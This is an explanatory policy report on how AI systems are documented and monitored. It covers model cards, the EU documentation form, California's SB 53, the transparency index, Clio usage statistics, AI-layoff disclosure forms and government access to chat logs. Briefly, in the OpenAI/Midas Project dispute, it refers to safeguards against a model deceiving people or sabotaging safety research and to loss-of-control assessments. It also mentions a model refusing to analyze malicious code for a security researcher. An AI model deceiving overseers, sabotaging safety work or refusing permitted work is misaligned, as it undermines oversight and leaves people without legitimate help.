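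The card has nine sections. The first gives basic details, such as who made the model and when. The second describes the intended uses and users and warns against unsuitable uses, for example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The third, on factors, lists the groups, equipment and conditions that might affect performance. The next three cover the metrics, the test data and the training data. The seventh gives the test results, broken down by group, and the last two cover ethical considerations and caveats.

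The results also cover combinations of groups, because separate results for each group can hide a problem that affects only people in both. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories. Since the company hired many women and many Black people, the judges thought it could not have discriminated against Black women.

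Mitchell and colleagues hoped that one short card would serve many readers, including other developers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people seeking a remedy for a model's decisions about them. They did not expect developers to reveal trade secrets, and they accepted that some could say little about their training data. They thought developers might write cards voluntarily, because buyers could then compare models and choose one that suited them.

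### Cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined how developers used model cards voluntarily. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face by October 2022, only 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used software to detect each section of a card by its keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

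| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few described how well it worked or where it failed, which the original card was mainly designed to report. Those who reported test results tended to give a single average for the whole test set, which can hide a failure on one group.

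Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to see whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with very short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards did not change. In one batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 48 percent). In the other, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as in the comparison group.

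Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is weak because they uploaded the two batches a week apart, in mid-November 2022, and Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each upload. The trial therefore only slightly supports the idea that developers gain users by documenting their models. Download counts also don't show whether a card helped anyone reject an unsuitable model, which would be a success for the card but would lower the count.

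Later studies use much smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90 percent of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and compute requirements. Roughly 60 percent covered unsuitable uses, and about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The figure for evaluation is far above the 15.4 percent of 2022, but the two studies chose and judged their cards differently, so the increase is poor evidence of progress. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares only ten cards with ethical guidelines for AI, and five of the cards come from a group that earlier studies had praised.

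### The European form and California's reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, but exempts some open-source models. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice can meet this requirement by completing its *Model Documentation Form*. The form covers the model's name, size, license and intended uses, and includes much more than the original card about how the developer built the model. The developer describes where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how much compute and energy the training took. Many fields have recommended lengths, from 20 words on architecture to 400 on the training process, which total about 3,000 words.

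The form has no field for test results, so it doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Developers of models with systemic risk document their tests separately, under the code's safety chapter.

The public has no right to see a completed form. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, must request specific items and state its legal basis and purpose. It can get the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. Companies that build products on the model receive some of the fields, but not the compute figure. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a copy of the code in an online archive of AI laws, adds that developers must normally answer these companies' further questions within 14 days. Developers must also keep old versions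 of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so officials should not have to match records by title, as they do with the American inventory. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the information.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency rules. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

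California requires more to be published but asks for less technical detail. The California State Assembly analysis called the state's law, SB 53, "very light-touch". A frontier developer's transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

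The framework is a separate document that explains how a large developer decides whether a model is dangerous and what the developer does if it is. A developer must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also allows a company to use a system card as its transparency report, so the law partly made an existing practice mandatory.

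| | Original model card | EU documentation form | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | Officials on request; some fields for companies that build on the model | Anyone |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes, or the prohibited uses | Yes |
| Training data | Where possible | In detail | No |
| Training compute | No | Yes | No |
| Test results | By group | No | Summary on catastrophic risk, large developers only |

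SB 53 doesn't require a model's transparency report to include the model's training compute, although the law applies only to models trained above a compute threshold. An outsider who finds no report for a model therefore can't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the developer broke the law.

### The Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what the large developers disclose is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers invited companies to submit reports on their own practices, searched for public information on six that submitted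 none, and let companies respond before the scores were final.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM received 95 points in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models.

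The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and adapted 36 older ones, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now must list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. The group of companies also changed, and seven submitted reports, down from 14 in 2024.

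Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the number of operations used to train its model (6 × 10²³), along with its energy use and carbon emissions. It withheld all three figures in 2025, although it still scored among the top three companies. Rescoring the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators, or at least reporting the nine unchanged indicators separately, would give a better estimate of the trend.

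### Boilerplate, narrow testing and legal caution

Forms encourage stock sentences, as the American federal inventory showed. On Hugging Face, 542 of the 639 environmental sections matched the template text of two automatic model-building tools. The templates probably displaced little handwritten text, because few developers wrote such a section themselves, and the tools also recorded carbon emissions. Disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is not for medical diagnosis, appeared in 89 percent of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models, compared with 12 percent overall. But the popular cards were also more likely to discuss the limits of the data (51 percent compared with 30 percent).

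Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a training section was rising, while the share with a limitations or evaluation section was falling. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so new models with short cards could account for the decline even if no one had shortened an older card. The evidence suggests that the average card became less complete, but not that boilerplate was the reason.

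Companies may also test only what a form covers, an example of Goodhart's law. The index has clearly influenced what they publish. In 2024, when companies first submitted reports, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But they probably already had some of this information, and publishing it takes much less effort than running a new test.

The new indicators of 2025 gave a rough test of whether companies had prepared for the old ones. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, and their scores fell by 2, 6, 29 and 14 points respectively. Scores would be expected to fall if companies had prepared for the old indicators, but also if the new ones were stricter. Even a clear result would be about what companies disclose, not which tests they run.

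California's SB 53 offers a better chance to check whether reporting rules narrow what developers test, which is still only a suspicion. The reports it requires cover catastrophic risk but don't have to include errors by race or sex, the subject that led to the first model cards. A researcher could count the tests that compare results across demographic groups in system cards from before and after the law took effect, then do the same for developers the law doesn't cover.

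Legal exposure gives companies a reason to write less or more vaguely. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The index's lower scores in 2025 are poor evidence of this effect, because the researchers assessed models chosen in May of that year, before SB 53 passed. Copyright lawsuits are an older source of exposure and might explain why companies say so little about training data. But companies were already secretive about it in the index's first edition, and they also have commercial reasons to keep it from competitors.

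Companies that signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than those that didn't. This is mild evidence against the idea that legal commitments make companies more guarded, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign. The frameworks that California requires would allow a better test. Major developers had published such documents voluntarily before the law, so a researcher could check whether any promises disappeared or became conditional in the new versions. The reasons that companies must now publish for each change would also help. For now, companies have a plausible motive to write more guarded documents, but there is no before-and-after evidence that they have done so.

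### A 28,000-word card and a 3,000-word form

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses 28 recent model and system cards into trading cards. At 240 words a minute, the card would take nearly two hours to read, and the text fields of the EU form, at their recommended lengths, would take about 13 minutes.

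The EU form has no place for most of what Free Systems chose to report about GPT-6 Astra. The trading card gives the model a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games. It also reports that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes, which a company buying the model would want to know. SB 53 would not require either result in a transparency report unless it was part of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk.

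The EU form would add figures that leading developers seldom publish, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data and compute, and it sets the unit and precision for many of them. An official with 20 completed forms could put the energy used to train each model into one table within an hour. No one can reliably tabulate the test results in system cards this way, because each developer chooses which tests to run, how to run them, and which results to include. Free Systems had to read the cards and decide for itself what was comparable.

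How a developer reached a conclusion is harder to record on a form. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, reported that the model had not shown "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. A regulator's form might reduce the finding to a box marked "no", which would hide how uncertain the answer was. That uncertainty soon became part of a legal dispute.

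Each system card could combine the two kinds of document, opening with a short table of standard figures followed by the developer's full explanation. SB 53 already lets companies put the required items inside a longer document. The EU's figures would have to become public for outsiders to benefit, and companies would probably most resist publishing those on compute and data.

### Holding a company to its own words

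A public claim gives outsiders something specific to check. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the release of GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project said that the framework called for safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

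OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own.

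SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If the framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading might excuse OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not the missing safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by changing the sentence in its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

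A violation could cost a company millions of dollars, but the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The case is good evidence that outsiders can use a published framework to challenge a company, but it doesn't yet show that a regulator will enforce one. The Midas Project relied on a fairly specific commitment, so a company could protect itself by making looser promises.

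In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, about OpenAI's Astra models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation should be easier to settle than the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. If an assessment that OpenAI had promised for a particular model were missing, that would be hard to explain away, unlike a missing bias audit in New York.

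An investigator could see more than the Midas Project can. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which would let the attorney general compare it with the public version.

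## Records of AI use, and use that leaves no record

A developer usually writes a model card before the public has used the model. Later use is recorded mainly in the logs of the company that runs the model. Those logs contain medical worries and business plans as well as evidence of misuse, so companies publish statistics drawn from them and keep the conversations private. Officials who want to know how people use AI therefore depend on the categories companies choose, and the statistics leave out any use that isn't logged.

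### From a request to a statistic

Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company uses a personal Claude account to draft a letter refusing a customer's claim. Anthropic stores the conversation and may later include it in a random sample that it analyzes with Clio, a system for studying conversations in bulk without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

An AI model first reads the conversation and writes a short description of the task, leaving out names and other private details. The letter might be described as "draft a letter denying an insurance claim". Clio converts this description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the descriptions by k-means clustering. This method starts with a set number of center points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each center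 to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

The clerk's letter might now be in a group with several hundred other business letters. A model reads examples from the group and gives it a title, such as "write formal business correspondence". Clio deletes any group with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still reveals something private. Clio then arranges the remaining groups under broader headings. In the figures Anthropic publishes, the letter is a tiny part of the percentage for writing.

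The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare uses, which probably include many of those that worry regulators most. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can be extracted from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. A request made once in every 100,000 conversations would appear about 10 times in a sample of one million, too few to be kept as its own group. In a sample of 10 million, it would appear about 100 times and could be kept. K-means might also put the rare request into a larger group whose title describes more common requests.

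Anthropic can look more closely at its own data than readers of its statistics can. It used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank well in search engines. A reviewer reading the requests one at a time could have missed the network, because some coordinated misuse can't be seen in any single conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94 percent to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than invented ones, so accuracy in practice may be lower. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries, though the researchers acknowledge that free text makes a formal privacy guarantee difficult. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is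 not a good reason to publish nothing.

OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard used a different method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Software removed personal details from about 1.1 million conversations, and language models then sorted the messages into categories. No one on the research team saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the total as 1.5 million conversations, probably because the study used more than one sample.

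Researchers can follow fixed categories like OpenAI's from month to month, but such categories cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to include. Clio builds its groups from the conversations, so it can find unexpected uses, but the groups may change between samples, which makes trends harder to measure.

### What the categories leave out

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results differ a good deal. Web and mobile app development alone accounted for more than 10 percent of Anthropic's sample of one million conversations. OpenAI found that people mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as looking for information and practical guidance. The difference may arise because programmers prefer Claude. Each company's figures describe its own customers, so an official could not rely on either set to describe AI use in general.

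Anthropic has since tried to record more than the task. A January 2026 report for its Economic Index, a regular series on how people use Claude, added measures of task complexity, the user's and Claude's skills, how much autonomy people gave Claude, whether it succeeded, and whether the use was for work, education or personal purposes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic produced these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts.

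Claude could probably tell that the clerk wanted the letter for work and got a finished draft. But the transcript would not show whether the company sent the letter, whether the refusal was lawful, or whether the clerk went home early or had to process twice as many claims. The customer whose claim the company refused has the most at stake but appears in the conversation only as a name, which Clio removes.

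Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in its June 2026 report, writing that it previously could not see Claude's effects outside user sessions. In April it had launched a survey asking people how AI was changing their work. The survey can capture outcomes that no log contains, but it depends on who answers and how well they judge the effects. The June report also added hourly data and a label for what each conversation produced, which give more detail about the sessions themselves.

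Businesses often reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. If the insurer built Claude into its claims system, Anthropic might see a million similar requests for letters from a single account. The record might not show which clerk made a request or whether anyone read the letter before it went out. Clio's rule about separate accounts would remove a group of requests that came from one customer, however large the group, and the Clio study left out business customers. The Economic Index includes businesses that buy access directly from Anthropic, but its "first-party" data does not cover those that use Claude through another company's cloud service.

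The published share of work-related use could fall even though the clerks were doing the same work. While the clerk uses a personal account, the employer has no record of the letters, but they can enter Clio's sample. If the employer then buys business accounts for its staff, it can keep records, but the letters drop out of the sample because the study excluded Team and Enterprise customers.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

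Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. The system's supplier and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the act lists what a log must contain: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it states what the logs are for and leaves most of the detail to the supplier. One supplier might log every score a hiring tool gives and whether a recruiter changed it, while another might log little beyond errors and updates.

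A good log of this kind could help an individual in a way that usage statistics cannot. A rejected applicant's lawyer might learn that the software gave a low score at 10:32 and that the recruiter confirmed the rejection four seconds later. That would be strong evidence that nobody had considered the application, although the log might not explain the score. But the logs normally stay with the companies unless an authority, or in some cases the police or a court, obtains them. The high-risk rules usually don't cover an office worker who drafts letters with a general chatbot, so the act would not require a log of that use.

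### The New York checkbox

American states have concentrated on jobs. The federal WARN Act requires employers to give notice of large layoffs, and New York has its own stricter version. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more information through these notices, and since March the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check it must then specify whether AI or another technology was responsible, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State*.

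National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. In December 2026, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* also reported zero for the first year. Other sources give very different figures.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York notices, first year | Companies that blamed AI or automation | 0 of more than 160 |
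| Gallup, June 2026 | Laid-off workers who named AI as the primary reason | 1% |
| Challenger, Gray and Christmas, January to November 2026 | US job cuts for which employers cited AI | 21% |
| SkillSyncer, to July 1, 2026 | Layoff events that cited AI or automation as a contributing cause | 56% |

The Challenger figure comes from Giella, and the Gallup and SkillSyncer figures come from National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The figures differ partly because they use different units. One large technology company can account for thousands of job cuts but file only a few notices. They also cover different periods, and employers cited AI far more often in 2026 than in 2025.

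If 5 percent of companies had laid people off partly because of AI and all of them answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 would check the box would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. At 1 percent, it would be 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 5. If companies answered honestly, the absence of checked boxes is therefore unlikely if AI was a fairly common cause of layoffs, but would not be surprising if it was a rare one.

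Employers also have different reasons to mention AI to different audiences. A chief executive who tells shareholders that AI has replaced staff can make a shrinking company sound modern. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, told shareholders in a letter that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Giving the same explanation on a state form doesn't benefit the company and may draw attention from politicians or unions. The AI question on New York's form is not in the state's WARN law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer it. They may also be unsure whether it asks if AI was a contributing cause or the only one.

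The notices also miss a lot of job losses. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, gives the filing thresholds in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. An employer with at least 50 full-time workers must file if it lays off 25 or more who make up at least a third of the workforce at one location, or 250 in total. An employer with 300 full-time workers at a single site could therefore lay off 99 without filing. LaMantia (2026) reports in *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* that Molly Kinder, who co-chairs Hochul's commission on the future of work, expects office jobs to disappear one or two at a time, unlike jobs lost in a factory closure. If she is right, many employers will never reach the thresholds.

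California and Connecticut are following New York despite these problems. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's begins in July 2027 and includes a quarterly statewide summary, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the amendment leaves the law's coverage thresholds and penalties unchanged. Better wording might persuade more employers to report AI as a cause, but the notices would still omit small layoffs and vacancies that employers never fill.

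### Why an employer's stated cause is weak evidence

Even an honest employer may be unable to say how many jobs AI eliminated. Suppose the insurer has 100 claims clerks. AI lets each clerk handle 25 percent more claims, and in the same year the number of claims falls by 10 percent. The company would need 90 clerks without AI but needs only 72 (90 / 1.25) with it, so it lays off 28.

If the company counts the fall in claims first, it attributes 10 layoffs to that and 18 to AI. If it counts AI first, it attributes 20 to AI and 8 to the fall in claims. It could also truthfully report zero AI layoffs by counting only those with no cause other than AI, or 28 by counting every layoff to which AI contributed.

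The proposed laws would make the question more precise without removing this problem. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, and a House version followed in June 2026. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report, within 30 days of the end of each quarter,

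- how many people they laid off;
- how many they hired;
- how many vacant positions they decided not to fill;
- how many people they were retraining.

They would count only cases "substantially due to" AI, a phrase the bill does not define. The Labor Department would publish the results and the underlying data, and would decide which private companies also had to report. Counting unfilled positions improves on layoff notices because it would include the gradual losses that Kinder describes. But the bill sets no penalty for a missing or false report and gives the department no independent figure to compare with the company's.

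New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and any publicly traded company operating in the state, to report every year on jobs and working hours lost or gained "in whole or in part" because of AI, on positions left unfilled, and on which tasks AI performs. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $500 a day. In August the bill's sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She had until the end of the year to decide.

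The insurer might reasonably report all 28 layoffs under New York's wording and 18 or 20 under the federal wording. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that employers' answers would be inconsistent, because most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, would rather have New York work with AI companies to get more timely information about AI use. The companies' logs would help show which tasks people give to AI, but a log of the clerk's letters would not show that another clerk had lost a job.

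Researchers can study AI's effects on work without asking employers for a cause. In 2023 and 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. That result describes the chatbots of those years, and today's models can do much more. The method is still better than a checkbox because employers don't decide whether a change in hours counts as an effect of AI. It works less well for jobs that companies never create, unless researchers also track hiring.

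### Unapproved use at work

An employer's records of AI use are incomplete if its staff use tools it has not approved. Many published estimates of unapproved use come from companies that sell software to detect it. One of the larger academic surveys, led by Nicole Gillespie at the University of Melbourne in collaboration with the consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. More than half of the employees who used AI said they had hidden it, for example by presenting AI-generated work as their own. Almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

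These are self-reports, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit to breaking a rule. People who hide their AI use are also not necessarily using an unapproved tool. An employee might write a report with the company's own chatbot and not mention it because colleagues would think less of the work. The employer would then have a log, but the manager who reads the report may not know that AI wrote it.

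In the Danish survey, about 47 percent of workers used chatbots when their employers did not encourage it, compared with 83 percent when employers did. Employers that want records of AI use may therefore get more of them by providing a good tool than by forbidding the others. The comparison doesn't show how many workers in the first group were breaking a rule, since an employer can decline to encourage chatbots without banning them.

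### Services without logs, and models run locally

Some services promise not to store conversations. Large business customers can also sign zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them. Clio excluded these customers. The provider still has billing records, which show roughly how much text the model processed, but it can't reconstruct the content later if someone suspects misuse.

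Using an open-weight model can leave even less of a record. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on a personal computer sends nothing to its developer and may keep no log. The website that supplied the file can count downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of use. One copy might serve 10,000 employees or never be opened, and automated software tests can download the same file repeatedly.

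Many people who use open-weight models don't run them at home. A company can run an open-weight model on a rented cloud server or build it into a product, and the company or the cloud service may keep detailed logs. A Slashdot post about the House inquiry into Chinese AI says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor can record what its customers do with Composer 2 even if Moonshot sees none of it. A regulator that asks only developers for records will miss those kept by the businesses that run the models.

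### Why companies adopt Chinese models

A congressional inquiry suggests that people choose open-weight models for reasons other than avoiding monitoring. If avoiding monitoring were the reason, stricter records at American AI companies would drive more of them away. The inquiry began in April 2026, when the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China opened a joint investigation into the national security risks of Chinese AI models and wrote to American companies that used them.

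Airbnb said Alibaba's Qwen model was "fast and cheap", according to the April letter to the company in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The July letter in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) acknowledged that American companies might choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customization.

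The letters are some evidence about the motives of large, well-known companies. The chairs consider the models a security risk, so they had no obvious reason to make those motives sound ordinary. But the inquiry was about China, and Airbnb had discussed its choice openly. A fraudster who runs a model locally to avoid a ban would not explain that choice to a reporter or receive a letter from Congress.

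Another motive appears in the Slashdot post, which quotes a committee aide who did not want American companies and cyber defenders to have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. A security researcher who does not mind being logged might still switch because an American model refuses to analyze malicious code. Avoiding restrictions can be hard to separate from avoiding surveillance, since providers often monitor conversations to enforce their restrictions.

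Customers who leave for a lower price create a gap in the developer's records, but this is not displacement in the sense of leaving because of the recording. The two call for different responses. If price is the main reason, few customers would return if AI companies stopped keeping logs, but cheaper American open-weight models might attract many of them. Neither change would necessarily give officials better records, because American open-weight models can also run locally.

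### What happens when access or identity rules change

To show displacement, researchers need a rule that changes on a known date and a way to follow people afterward. Italy came close to providing both in 2023, when its data protection authority moved against ChatGPT over privacy on March 31 and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also showed that Italians made more use of tools that get around blocks.

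The Italian episode shows how quickly some people will look for another route to an AI service. But the authority had restricted the service itself rather than introduced a new record that people might want to avoid. Someone who reached ChatGPT through a server in France also still appeared in OpenAI's logs, but as a user in France, so the use was missing from Italy's statistics.

Identity checks are a closer test, though the best evidence on them comes from pornography websites. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied American states that required these sites to verify visitors' ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell 51 percent, while searches for the largest that did not rose 48 percent. Searches for VPN services, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose 24 percent. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance and compared each state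 with a weighted combination of states without such laws.

Deterrence alone doesn't easily explain that pattern, since people who had given up would not search for a rival site or a VPN. But the percentages have different baselines, so they don't show what share of the lost visitors switched to either one. The data also cover searches, not visits. In most of the states, Pornhub, the compliant site, blocked everyone instead of checking ages, so much of the effect came from a closure. People may also be more embarrassed to show identification to a pornography site than to a company that helps them write code.

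AI companies have introduced identity checks of their own. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some business customers for government identification before they could use its most advanced models through the API. OpenAI's logs can show which customers stopped sending requests, but not whether they gave up on the work or took it elsewhere. A marketplace such as OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models, could count how many of its customers switched to a model that didn't require identification after the change.

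## What governments can do with the information

Customers who avoid an identity check may just dislike the trouble, but some worry about who will read the record. That worry can be reasonable even when the record is accurate, because police, litigants and thieves can all use it. Chat logs are the most sensitive AI records because people tell chatbots things that no developer would put on a form.

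### Access to conversations

American investigators can use a subpoena to get an account holder's name, email address and payment details, but usually need a search warrant for what the person wrote. OpenAI publishes counts of both kinds of request, and of emergency requests.

| Requests to OpenAI | Account details | Conversations and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
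| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports and the last from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The total rose from 71 to 794, though ChatGPT also gained users over that time. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI handed over data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests. Over the same six months Anthropic granted both of the content requests it received and seven of the 20 requests for account details.

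National security demands appear only as ranges. OpenAI's figure for the second half of 2025 was 0–249, so it could have received none or as many as 249.

The authorities receive far more information from reports OpenAI files than from requests they make. In the first half of 2026, the company made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes them to police, or about 160 for every government request. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it.

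For other data, OpenAI's policy on government requests, in effect since January, requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic says it notifies users of a request unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency.

Police can also use prompts to identify the person who wrote them. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American child-safety case in which someone shared ChatGPT prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover FBI officer, and the government used the prompts to seek the user's identity. Abdalla considers that demand well limited, and it helped solve the case. But a government could use the same method to find everyone who asked a chatbot about a planned protest. AI agents could expose even more, because an agent connected to someone's email and browser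 may have access to private messages, browsing history and passwords.

The simplest safeguard is for companies to keep less data, since they can hand over only what they have retained and can link to a user. But companies also use old conversations to personalize their services and investigate misuse, so keeping less makes both harder.

A court can override that safeguard. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this included temporary chats, and API output that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. In June a district judge refused to reconsider the order. He reasoned that some users probably wanted to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order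 To Preserve User Data* (2025). That may be true of some users, but the order also covered everyone else's deleted chats.

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that fall. Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) reports that the logs already saved remained accessible, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. The magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats, a small part of the "tens of billions" it held, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the company began filtering out copied text.

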